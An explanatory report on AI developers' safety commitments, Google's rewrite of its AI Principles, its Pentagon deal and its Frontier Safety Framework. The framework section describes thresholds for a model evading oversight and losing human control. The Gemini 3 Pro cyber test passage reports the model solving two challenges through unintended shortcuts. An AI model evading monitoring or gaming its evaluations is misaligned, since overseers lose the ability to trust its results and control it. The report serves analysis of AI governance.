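# AI safety commitments at Google and other large developers: what they promise, how firms defend them and what firms do

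## What AI companies promise, and how a promise can be checked

AI safety commitments are public promises by the developers of the most capable AI models about how they will limit the harm those models can do. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and a number of smaller firms have made them. The harms include biased or false answers, help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and a model escaping its developer's control. Most of the promises are voluntary, meaning no law required them when the company made them. The company usually chooses the wording, does the work and reports the results. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to some of these commitments, but the companies still write their own rules.

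### The kinds of commitment

The oldest and loosest kind of promise is the general principle. In a report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, Google (2025) described its AI Principles as a guide to pursuing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Few people would object to that, and it would be hard to show that Google had broken it, because Google itself weighs the benefits against the risks.

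Companies have also made pledges together with governments. Here a group of firms agrees to one common text, and a government announces it.

A safety framework is a narrower, more technical kind of promise. It is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe dangers and for what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Twelve companies had a framework by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

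Finally, companies publish reports on individual models. Google publishes model cards, short documents on what a model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish longer versions called system cards. These reports matter to outsiders because they are often the only public evidence that a company ran its promised tests on a particular product.

### What the companies agreed with governments

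In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more firms joined in September. In the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised that both their own staff and outsiders would red-team every major public release in scope, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. They agreed to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.

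The companies also promised to publish a report for each significant new release. Each report was to cover the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

The eight commitments set no thresholds, and nothing in them obliges a company to keep a model off the market, whatever the test results. Their scope is also ambiguous. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", examples of which include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers practically every later flagship model. If it means the day of release, the pledge does not cover a model that only matches its best rival, and its maker does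 not have to report on it.

The G7 governments took a different route in October 2023. Their *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance that organisations "may endorse", and companies did not sign it. Its eleven actions overlap heavily with the White House list. Under the code, developers should test at several points in a model's life, especially before release, using both internal and independent external testers. They should also publish transparency reports for all new significant releases and keep them up to date. This reporting applies to advanced AI systems generally, while the White House list limits it to models beyond the frontier. The code's only provision on thresholds is a general statement that organisations should not build or release systems posing substantial risks to safety, security or human rights,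 with no method for identifying those systems.

The Hiroshima code has had a reporting scheme since February 2025, when the OECD began inviting organisations to answer a long questionnaire about their practices. Google filed its answers that April. The OECD publishes submissions as they arrive, without reviewing or verifying them. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, read the first 24 and found most answers high-level and difficult to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or piloting. The form was partly to blame, because its questions were often about whether an organisation did something and not how. The OECD introduced a more structured version in May 2026 and invites organisations to update their answers every year, but taking part is still voluntary (OECD, 2026).

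The commitments that sixteen organisations, including Google, made at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 introduced risk thresholds. The wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to assess risks before releasing a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. It would develop a model further or release it only if it judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

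That is a much stronger promise than anything in the White House text. But the company sets the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and estimates the residual risk itself. It may also withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies may change their approach later, as long as they say so publicly and give reasons.

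In a part of the Seoul text that needs no interpretation, every signatory committed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten months later, METR's list of published frameworks included ten of the original sixteen signatories.

### How a safety framework works

The basic safety promise is an if-then commitment. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer will tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time. A working framework turns such a commitment into a sequence of threshold, test, safeguard and decision.

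A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could contribute to serious harm unless the company adds safeguards. To set one, a company starts from a threat model, which describes a plausible way the harm could happen, and works out what a model would have to be able to do for it to happen that way. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. The "Critical" level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google calls its thresholds for severe harm Critical Capability Levels.

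Most such thresholds are descriptions in words, so people can disagree about whether a model fits them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with aviation and nuclear power, where risk limits are explicit numbers. A few AI companies use figures. Magic, a small coding-model developer, promised to run its full programme of danger testing if its models scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark. Anyone can check such a score, though it is only a rough measure of danger.

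Testing is difficult because evaluators cannot run the real experiment. They use substitutes, such as questions written with biologists or trials that measure how far novices get with the model's help. A superficial test makes a model look safer than it is, so seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a promise to draw out the model's full abilities. Companies test models during training and before release, and some repeat the tests afterwards. Microsoft, for example, set a maximum gap of six months between tests.

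The tests sometimes trigger the rules. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Safeguards come in two kinds. One protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. The other limits what ordinary users can get from the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse or vetting customers. Some companies then write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

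In the frameworks METR compared, a person or committee inside the company then makes the decision. At Anthropic it was the chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, at Cohere the chief scientist, at Microsoft a group of executive officers, and at Naver the board. Google's document referred to "the appropriate governance function". If the safeguards fall short, the company is supposed to stop. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

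### Five questions to ask of a promise

The same five questions work on all of these documents, from a one-line principle to a forty-page framework.

What a company has promised depends largely on the verb. "Aims to share" commits it only to an intention, so it is a weaker promise than "will publish". Google's September 2025 framework used the weaker form for telling governments about a dangerous model. OpenAI's framework used a firm verb but added a condition, saying the company would work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible".

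A promise that sounds general can cover very little if it applies only under certain conditions. Google's intention to inform governments applied only where a model had reached a Critical Capability Level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to overall public safety. A company that believes its safeguards work may never meet that condition. The White House scope clause is another example.

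The company that makes a promise usually also decides whether it was kept. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy went further than most by calling for a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer was to check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

So far, outsiders can seldom verify a company's promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says outside checks are scarce because most frameworks are new, little information is public and there are no standard external audits. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself do harm. But a reader cannot tell whether a company redacted something for that reason or to avoid embarrassment.

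A firm can change its safety framework alone, and firms often do. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to the reference list of *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), seven months after METR quoted version 2.2. A revision can be legitimate, because the science advances and an outdated test is worthless, but readers need to be able to see what changed.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of company frameworks and compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Those accounts left out 30% of the changes. The figure rises to 64% when it includes changes that a company mentioned without making clear what had happened to the commitment. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That share is probably somewhat high, because Zhu counts a change that partly strengthens and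 partly weakens a commitment as a weakening, and because an AI model did the first round of coding with no second person coding independently. Anthropic does well on disclosure specifically. Since version 2.2 of its framework, it has published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

A promise to publish something is easier to check when it states how often. In its 2025 report to the OECD, Google was asked how often it updates its public documentation. It answered that it releases its Responsible AI Progress Report "annually", and that model cards and technical reports are "published regularly".

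Readers can check the first sentence against publication dates. Google published a progress report in February 2025, and *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) announced the next one a year later. Google could end the series without anyone's permission, but readers would notice within months. The sentence about model cards is too vague to check. Google could satisfy it by publishing a card on the day of release, half a year later, or only for every second model. Readers could have checked a promise such as "We publish a model card no later than the day a model becomes available to the public." The White House pledge can be checked in part, since it calls for a report on each significant release but sets no deadline.

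Unfortunately, the firm wording applies to the progress report, a general overview. Test results for a particular model are in the model cards and technical reports.

Even a clearly worded promise does not guarantee that a company's staff will follow it. Organisational sociologists use the term "decoupling" when an organisation displays a formal policy that does not govern what it does. Zhu traces the term to John Meyer and Brian Rowan and to Nils Brunsson. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a paper on product managers and AI ethics, points out that publishing a principle does not prove decoupling; the test is whether the principle becomes regular practice.

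## Google's "bold and responsible" position and the rewriting of its AI Principles

Google's AI Principles grew out of a staff revolt over a military contract. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse surveillance drone footage as one step in choosing targets. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and several resigned. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that management resisted at first, then chose not to renew the contract. The work was worth only a few million dollars, and the data company Palantir took it over.

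The Principles that Google published that year had a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes two of its entries, which ruled out AI for weapons with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping someone to injure them, and AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and resigned over the events of 2026. He is therefore a partisan source for much of what follows, but the quoted wording is Google's.

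By Turner's account, the list led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. But it never ruled out military customers as such, and the phrase "principal purpose" left much room for general tools that soldiers might also use. In December 2022, with the list still in force, Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud computing contract.

Turner writes that Google promised, when it bought DeepMind in 2014, that the laboratory's technology would never be used for military or weapons purposes. In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the making or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, also signed it.

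### The argument for being bold and responsible

Google introduced the slogan five years later, under commercial pressure. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 January 2023, Manyika, Dean and colleagues (2023) published a statement of Google's views on AI, describing innovations the company was developing and delivering "boldly and responsibly". Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also signed the statement. James Manyika had joined Google the year before to run a new department for technology and society.

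In a *Washington Post* profile of Manyika that year, De Vynck traced the phrase "bold and responsible" to months of discussion among these executives. It soon appeared in every executive interview on AI and in the company's quarterly financial reports. When Google merged its two main research groups into Google DeepMind, it said the purpose was "the bold and responsible development of general AI".

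Manyika (2023) set out the reasoning in *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start*, published on 10 May during Google's annual developer conference. He defined the approach as maximising AI's benefits to society while addressing its challenges, guided by the AI Principles. He admitted a "natural tension" between these two aims but argued that Google could use it productively, because a company can be "truly bold in the long-term" only if it is responsible from the start.

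He left out the steps in between, but they are easy to supply. A company that wants to put AI into search, medicine and schools needs users, regulators and business customers to trust it. A harmful product reduces that trust, and repairing a product after release is harder than building it carefully. Early caution therefore leaves room for more ambitious work later. By saying "in the long-term", Manyika allows that caution may well have drawbacks in the short term.

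If he is right, Google should sometimes hold back a product or turn down money, and accept a noticeable loss that year. It should also keep its own limits when a competitor ignores them, since that is when they look likely to lose it the most business. Companies that skip early precautions should run into more trouble later, though testing that would require industry-wide evidence.

However, Manyika defends responsibility as a means to long-run boldness, so his argument supports only the kinds of responsibility that eventually help a company be bold. Declining to build weapons may never do that, so someone could accept everything he wrote and still see no reason to keep the 2018 list.

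Manyika gave Google's experimental Universal Translator service as an example of restraint. It dubs a video into another language and adjusts the speaker's lips to match. This could help people follow lectures in a foreign language, but it could also help someone fake a speech, so Google added guardrails and gave access only to authorised partners. Being bold "doesn't mean hurry up", Manyika said. He also told De Vynck that Google had launched its chatbot Bard on an older model with more training and adjustment behind it, rather than a more powerful, unproven one.

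Bard is a mixed case, though. De Vynck describes its release in March 2023 as a rush to catch up with ChatGPT. Months later, Google still labelled it an "experiment" while offering it in nearly every country. Bard often made things up, and a *Washington Post* investigation found that several chatbots, including Bard, had recommended dangerously low-calorie diets and tapeworms for weight loss. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society told De Vynck that Google's products were already doing harm, and that large technology companies were calling for regulation while releasing products with little or no oversight. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher who had spent time at Google as a visitor, thought "bold and responsible" sounded like a slogan.

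### What Google changed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the Principles with a shorter set under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The first two come from Manyika's slogan. Google's *AI Principles* also reuses the opening sentence of his post, that the company's approach "must be both bold and responsible", but omits his admission that the two can be in tension.

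| Subject | 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not pursue AI for weapons designed or used mainly to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google will not pursue AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Google will use oversight and due diligence "to align with" such principles, along with user goals and social responsibility |
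| Risk of harm | Where the risk is material, Google will proceed only if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh it | Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Bias, testing and privacy | Commitments to avoid unfair bias, test for safety and design for privacy | Similar commitments, plus respect for intellectual property |

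The rewrite kept most of the ordinary commitments in some form but removed the whole list of excluded uses. The text still mentions international law, but as one of several things oversight should take into account rather than as a reason to refuse a project. The same clause also lists user goals, which could conflict with international law when the user is an army.

Google already weighed benefits against risks under its 2018 AI Principles, but only within fixed limits, so nobody there had to decide whether a particular weapons contract would do more good than harm. Since 2025, Google has had to make that decision, and it can make it anew for each customer.

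Google's explanation, quoted in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, was that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, also argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. This is a serious reason for doing defence work, because a democracy that buys AI only from companies with no interest in ethics is unlikely to get better-behaved AI. But it doesn't justify everything Google removed. It is hard to see why helping democracies compete requires the freedom to assist surveillance that violates international norms.

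Turner grants Hassabis's premise about competition with authoritarian states but rejects his conclusion, arguing that Google could supply a democratic government with AI for some uses and rule out others by contract. He also objects to calling the new test a principle, because he thinks a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it once the benefits look large.

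Hassabis later told staff that nothing had changed about the Principles. The table above shows that the text did change, but he may have meant that the same people still reviewed projects with the same care. At a staff meeting in January 2026, DeepMind's head of global affairs, Tom Lue, described a "robust process" for defence partnerships, guided by the balance of benefits and risks, according to Claw Times's summary of a *Business Insider* report.

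Some evidence suggests that the process can stop a project. Google had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for directing swarms of autonomous drones by voice, but it withdrew on 11 February 2026, a year after it deleted the weapons ban. The Next Web reports that, according to records Bloomberg reviewed, an internal ethics review preceded the decision. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and the public learned of the ethics review only through the press, more than two months later. A published ban would have let outsiders know what decision to expect.

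### What the yearly progress reports contain

In his 2023 post, Manyika pointed readers to Google's annual progress reports for evidence of how Google puts the Principles into practice. When Richardson and King announced the latest report on 18 February 2026, they called the Principles "north star standards" for Google's research, product development and business decisions. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) ends with a fresh commitment to be "bold in our innovation, responsible in our development" and to work with others.

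The report gives useful detail about procedure. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, and other forums review the products built on them. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, advises on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Google names outside organisations that tested its models, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Google also says that when Gemini, its main family of models, carries out tasks in the Chrome browser, a second model can veto actions that don't match what the user wanted, and a person must confirm payments and social media posts.

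Google reports much less about results. Its Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, nearly one a day, which probably took a lot of skilled work. But Google doesn't report how many exercises found a serious fault, how many faults it fixed before release, or whether any of them delayed a product. Without that information, readers can't tell how effective the exercises were. Google also says Gemini 3 became better at resisting hidden malicious instructions, but gives no figure. It leaves the tests for severe dangers to a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework.

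Much of the document is about benefits, such as flood forecasts, screening for diabetic eye disease and tools for genetics. Google presents these as part of responsibility, which it says includes "enabling broad access" to AI as well as preventing bad outcomes. This is partly right, since withholding a good flood warning also does harm. But it makes the tension Manyika described harder to see, because a company can then improve its record on responsibility by being bolder about releasing useful products.

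The report does not mention military work. In December 2025, two months before the report, the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a service for its staff powered by Gemini. Google had left the drone contest a week before Richardson and King's post. The foreword mentions the revision of the Principles and explains that Google wanted to reflect its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks, but it does not say that the revision removed a list of forbidden uses.

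Google has kept using the slogan. On its undated policy page, *Our views on AI Policy*, which features the February report, Google says it is "committed to advancing AI – boldly and responsibly". In a 2026 Bloomberg interview reported in Kanchwala's *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (2026), Manyika argued that AI's capabilities should not advance faster than the management of its risks.

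The tone inside the company was more hurried. On 5 August 2026 Pichai told DeepMind staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work", in a message published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis, who was giving up day-to-day control of the laboratory, wrote that it was critical to get the next steps right for humanity. Neither used the phrase "bold and responsible", but they were announcing a reorganisation, so the omission proves little. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, Google was reorganising under pressure because Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models in the meantime.

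### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement amended an existing contract worth $200 million, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). The military connects its own systems directly to Google's models, and Google does no custom development for it. Gemini was already available to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems.

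The contract does mention the two uses that worried Google's staff most. The Next Web quotes a clause stating that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The quoted clause does not define "appropriate", and legal experts told Nolan that it places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reports that Google has no veto over how the military uses its models, and that it cannot observe that use because classified networks are cut off from the public internet.

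Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings and content filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, reads this as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Two months earlier, Google had listed safety filters in its progress report among its main protections against harmful output.

A lot depends on what surveillance the law forbids. American law restricts the government from spying on citizens without a warrant, but agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that feeding such data to an AI system is currently lawful, even where it amounts in practice to mass surveillance, so "any lawful purpose" allows roughly what the staff feared.

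Google defended the agreement as normal and patriotic. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters Google still believed nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In a memo to staff, Google wrote that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

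Google could also point out that OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. This is a fair description of the market but a poor defence of "responsible from the start", because Manyika's argument is useful only if a company keeps its limits after its rivals have dropped theirs. Google may not even have matched its rivals. OpenAI's contract appeared to include some guarantee against domestic mass surveillance, and Bullock found none in Google's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undo the guarantee.

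Google's better defence is that it sells a general tool and declines to build weapons. The drone withdrawal fits that distinction. One DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run inside a drone, and that the real worry was the precedent for more capable systems. The agreement might even have passed the 2018 test on weapons, since injuring people is not Gemini's principal purpose, though it would have been harder to reconcile with the entry on surveillance. But the agreement puts Gemini on a network that the military uses for mission planning and targeting, and Google cannot see how it is used there. Whether Google is supplying a tool or a weapon therefore depends on what the military chooses to do with it.

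Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had refused the same demand two months earlier. Its Pentagon contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February 2026 the Pentagon gave it a Friday deadline to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. As of May, Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. The episode shows that a large developer could refuse, but also that Google's fear of the consequences was realistic. Even a company with firm limits in its contract learns little about how the military uses its model. Turner, who admires Anthropic's stand, notes that its chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school. Google was meanwhile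 investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic.

Staff had tried to prevent the agreement. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms that would allow missile defence but rule out autonomous targeting without human control. It also called for a review body to advise on contracts and a yearly report telling Google's AI employees each time management overruled it. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan. By Turner's account they never did, and Google signed within the month. More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that refusing was the only way Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses, but Google went ahead with the agreement within about a day.

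Several people then left. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June. Turner published his account in July. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, followed in October. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people. She also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military and had come to doubt that general-purpose AI would do more good than harm. Jeff Dean left in August to start a new company with Google as an investor, but nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon.

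These numbers are small for a laboratory of DeepMind's size. In May 2024, 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter against military contracts, about 5% of the staff according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Around a thousand people across Google eventually signed the 2026 letter, a quarter of the Maven total. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told *Fortune* that fewer people signed partly because layoffs have made staff more cautious, and partly because after 2018 Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Some employees didn't know about the letter, or even about the deal, which Google never announced internally.

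In May, DeepMind employees in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions. Fortune (2026) reports that 98% of members of one of them, the Communication Workers Union, at DeepMind backed the move, though the company's wider staff had not voted. The employees seeking recognition want an end to American and Israeli military use of Google's AI, an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership* reports that they also want Google to restore its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance.

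## How Google's Frontier Safety Framework works

Google sets out its tests and thresholds in its 20-page *Frontier Safety Framework*, not in its AI Principles. The current version, 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). Rijo (2026) found in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* that it was still the newest edition five months later.

The framework applies to models whose general abilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. Other company policies cover biased answers, ordinary misinformation and most everyday misuse.

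The framework's main unit is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in one of the ways Google foresees. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower and cover "significant but not severe" harm. Each CCL also has an alert threshold slightly below it, because models improve between rounds of tests and Google wants a warning before a model reaches the CCL.

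### The dangers Google tests for

Google has defined five CCLs and two TCLs. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and ML R&D for machine learning research and development.

| Domain | Threshold | What a model at this level can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
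| CBRN | Uplift (TCL) | Help the same people enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | No set level |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
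| ML R&D and misalignment | Stealth and Situational Awareness (TCL) | Understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | No set level |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, as shown by actual use | Level 3 |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Automation level 1 (CCL) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 |

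"Uplift" means the extra help a person gets from the model, compared with a world without generative AI. In the CBRN domain, Google has in mind a group with some money and skill but no state laboratory behind it. In the cyber domain, it worries that attacks that once needed an expensive team will become cheap. The harmful manipulation domain concerns people who use a very persuasive model to change opinions or behaviour on a large scale. Google calls its work on manipulation exploratory and expects it to change.

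The ML R&D thresholds cover a less direct danger, that a model that does AI research could bring on all the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. For misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, Google asks whether the model could work out how people are monitoring it and hide what it does. A model that can do neither is unlikely to do great damage, whatever its aims.

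The two CBRN thresholds differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI. Google does not explain where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins, so a reader cannot tell what kind of attack would count towards which threshold.

The security levels in the table describe how well a model's weights are protected from theft and tampering. Google takes the levels from RAND, an American research institute, which ranks defences from 1 to 5 by the attackers they should withstand. Level 2 is meant to stop professional but opportunistic hackers, level 3 to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and levels 4 and 5 to stop increasingly determined state hackers.

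Google added "Security Level 2+" to that scale. It combines level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states. Google DeepMind's examples include background checks on staff with sensitive access, isolated environments for handling untrusted data, mock attacks that imitate skilled adversaries, and a response team on duty around the clock. RAND deals with much the same attackers at level 3, so 2+ falls between levels 2 and 3. For levels 3 and 4, Google lists further measures, such as isolating the weights and preventing anyone from getting access alone.

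Google gives reasons for not choosing higher security levels. For CBRN, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. That seems incomplete, because a more capable thief could sell or publish the weights. For cyber, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects automated defences to limit the harm and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. It also adopts only RAND's goals at each level, not the measures RAND lists, so outsiders have no checklist for judging whether it complies.

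### From the first test to the release decision

Google first identifies risks that could become significant or severe, drawing on its own experts and outside research, and writes specific scenarios for each. These currently fall into the four domains in the table.

Google then assesses inherent risk, which is how dangerous a model would be with no safeguards. It carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Most of the evidence comes from early warning evaluations, which test the abilities that the scenarios require. Google tries to give the model suitable tools and extra computing time, since people who misuse it may do the same.

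Google gives later versions of a model a lighter check after each round of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training. It repeats the full assessment only if a version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

The mitigation step begins when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google examines how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL) and writes a response plan. Besides protecting the model's weights, Google can use refusal training, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose its measures, because it cannot predict what a future model will need.

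Google then estimates the risk that remains by attacking its own safeguards and considering how likely people are to get around them. If the model has reached a CCL, staff must also write a safety case.

The last step is risk acceptance. A model below every CCL and TCL passes. A model that has reached a misuse CCL passes if Google judges the remaining risk acceptable and the weights have either the recommended security or security that Google considers adequate. The ML R&D rules are similar, except that the safeguards must also cover "high-risk internal deployment", meaning staff uses that could enable a severe scenario, such as automating AI research.

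Google can therefore release a model that has crossed a CCL if it decides the safeguards are good enough. The text implies that Google would otherwise hold the model back, but it contains no procedure for a halt and no conditions for ending one.

### Gemini 3 Pro: one assessment from start to finish

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 under version 3.0 of the framework, which defined the five CCLs in the same words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers every domain. Its cyber assessment is the most informative because the model set off a warning in that domain.

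To build the cyber tests, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware and state espionage. It divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to the final act, and asked one or two specialists per attack what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. Google used this analysis to choose four skills to test: reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden.

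Google then worked with an outside partner to build 50 challenges, 12 of them hard enough to test an experienced professional. In each, Gemini 3 Pro had to gain enough access to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model could run commands, write code and search the web. It had 75 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. It solved two of the 11 through shortcuts the designers had not intended, but Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them without the shortcuts. It also had better tools than its predecessors, which account for some unknown part of the improvement. The result put it over the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had also exceeded.

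Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for models and had prepared 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from end to end, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

Solving none of the 13 challenges is a clear result, and the decision looks reasonable. But the results were preliminary, and Google did not publish how many challenges a model would have to solve to reach the CCL. The scoring may also miss relevant capabilities, because a model that completes four stages of a five-stage attack scores the same as one that completes none. The CCL is about help to human attackers, who might complete the remaining stage themselves.

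For CBRN, Google asked the new model multiple-choice and open questions, had experts try to extract dangerous help from it, and used tests by outside groups. The model's answers were mostly accurate but not detailed enough for someone with modest resources to act on, and their main benefit was saving time. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable, but added little to what was already on the web. Google also looked at early results from a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the new model.

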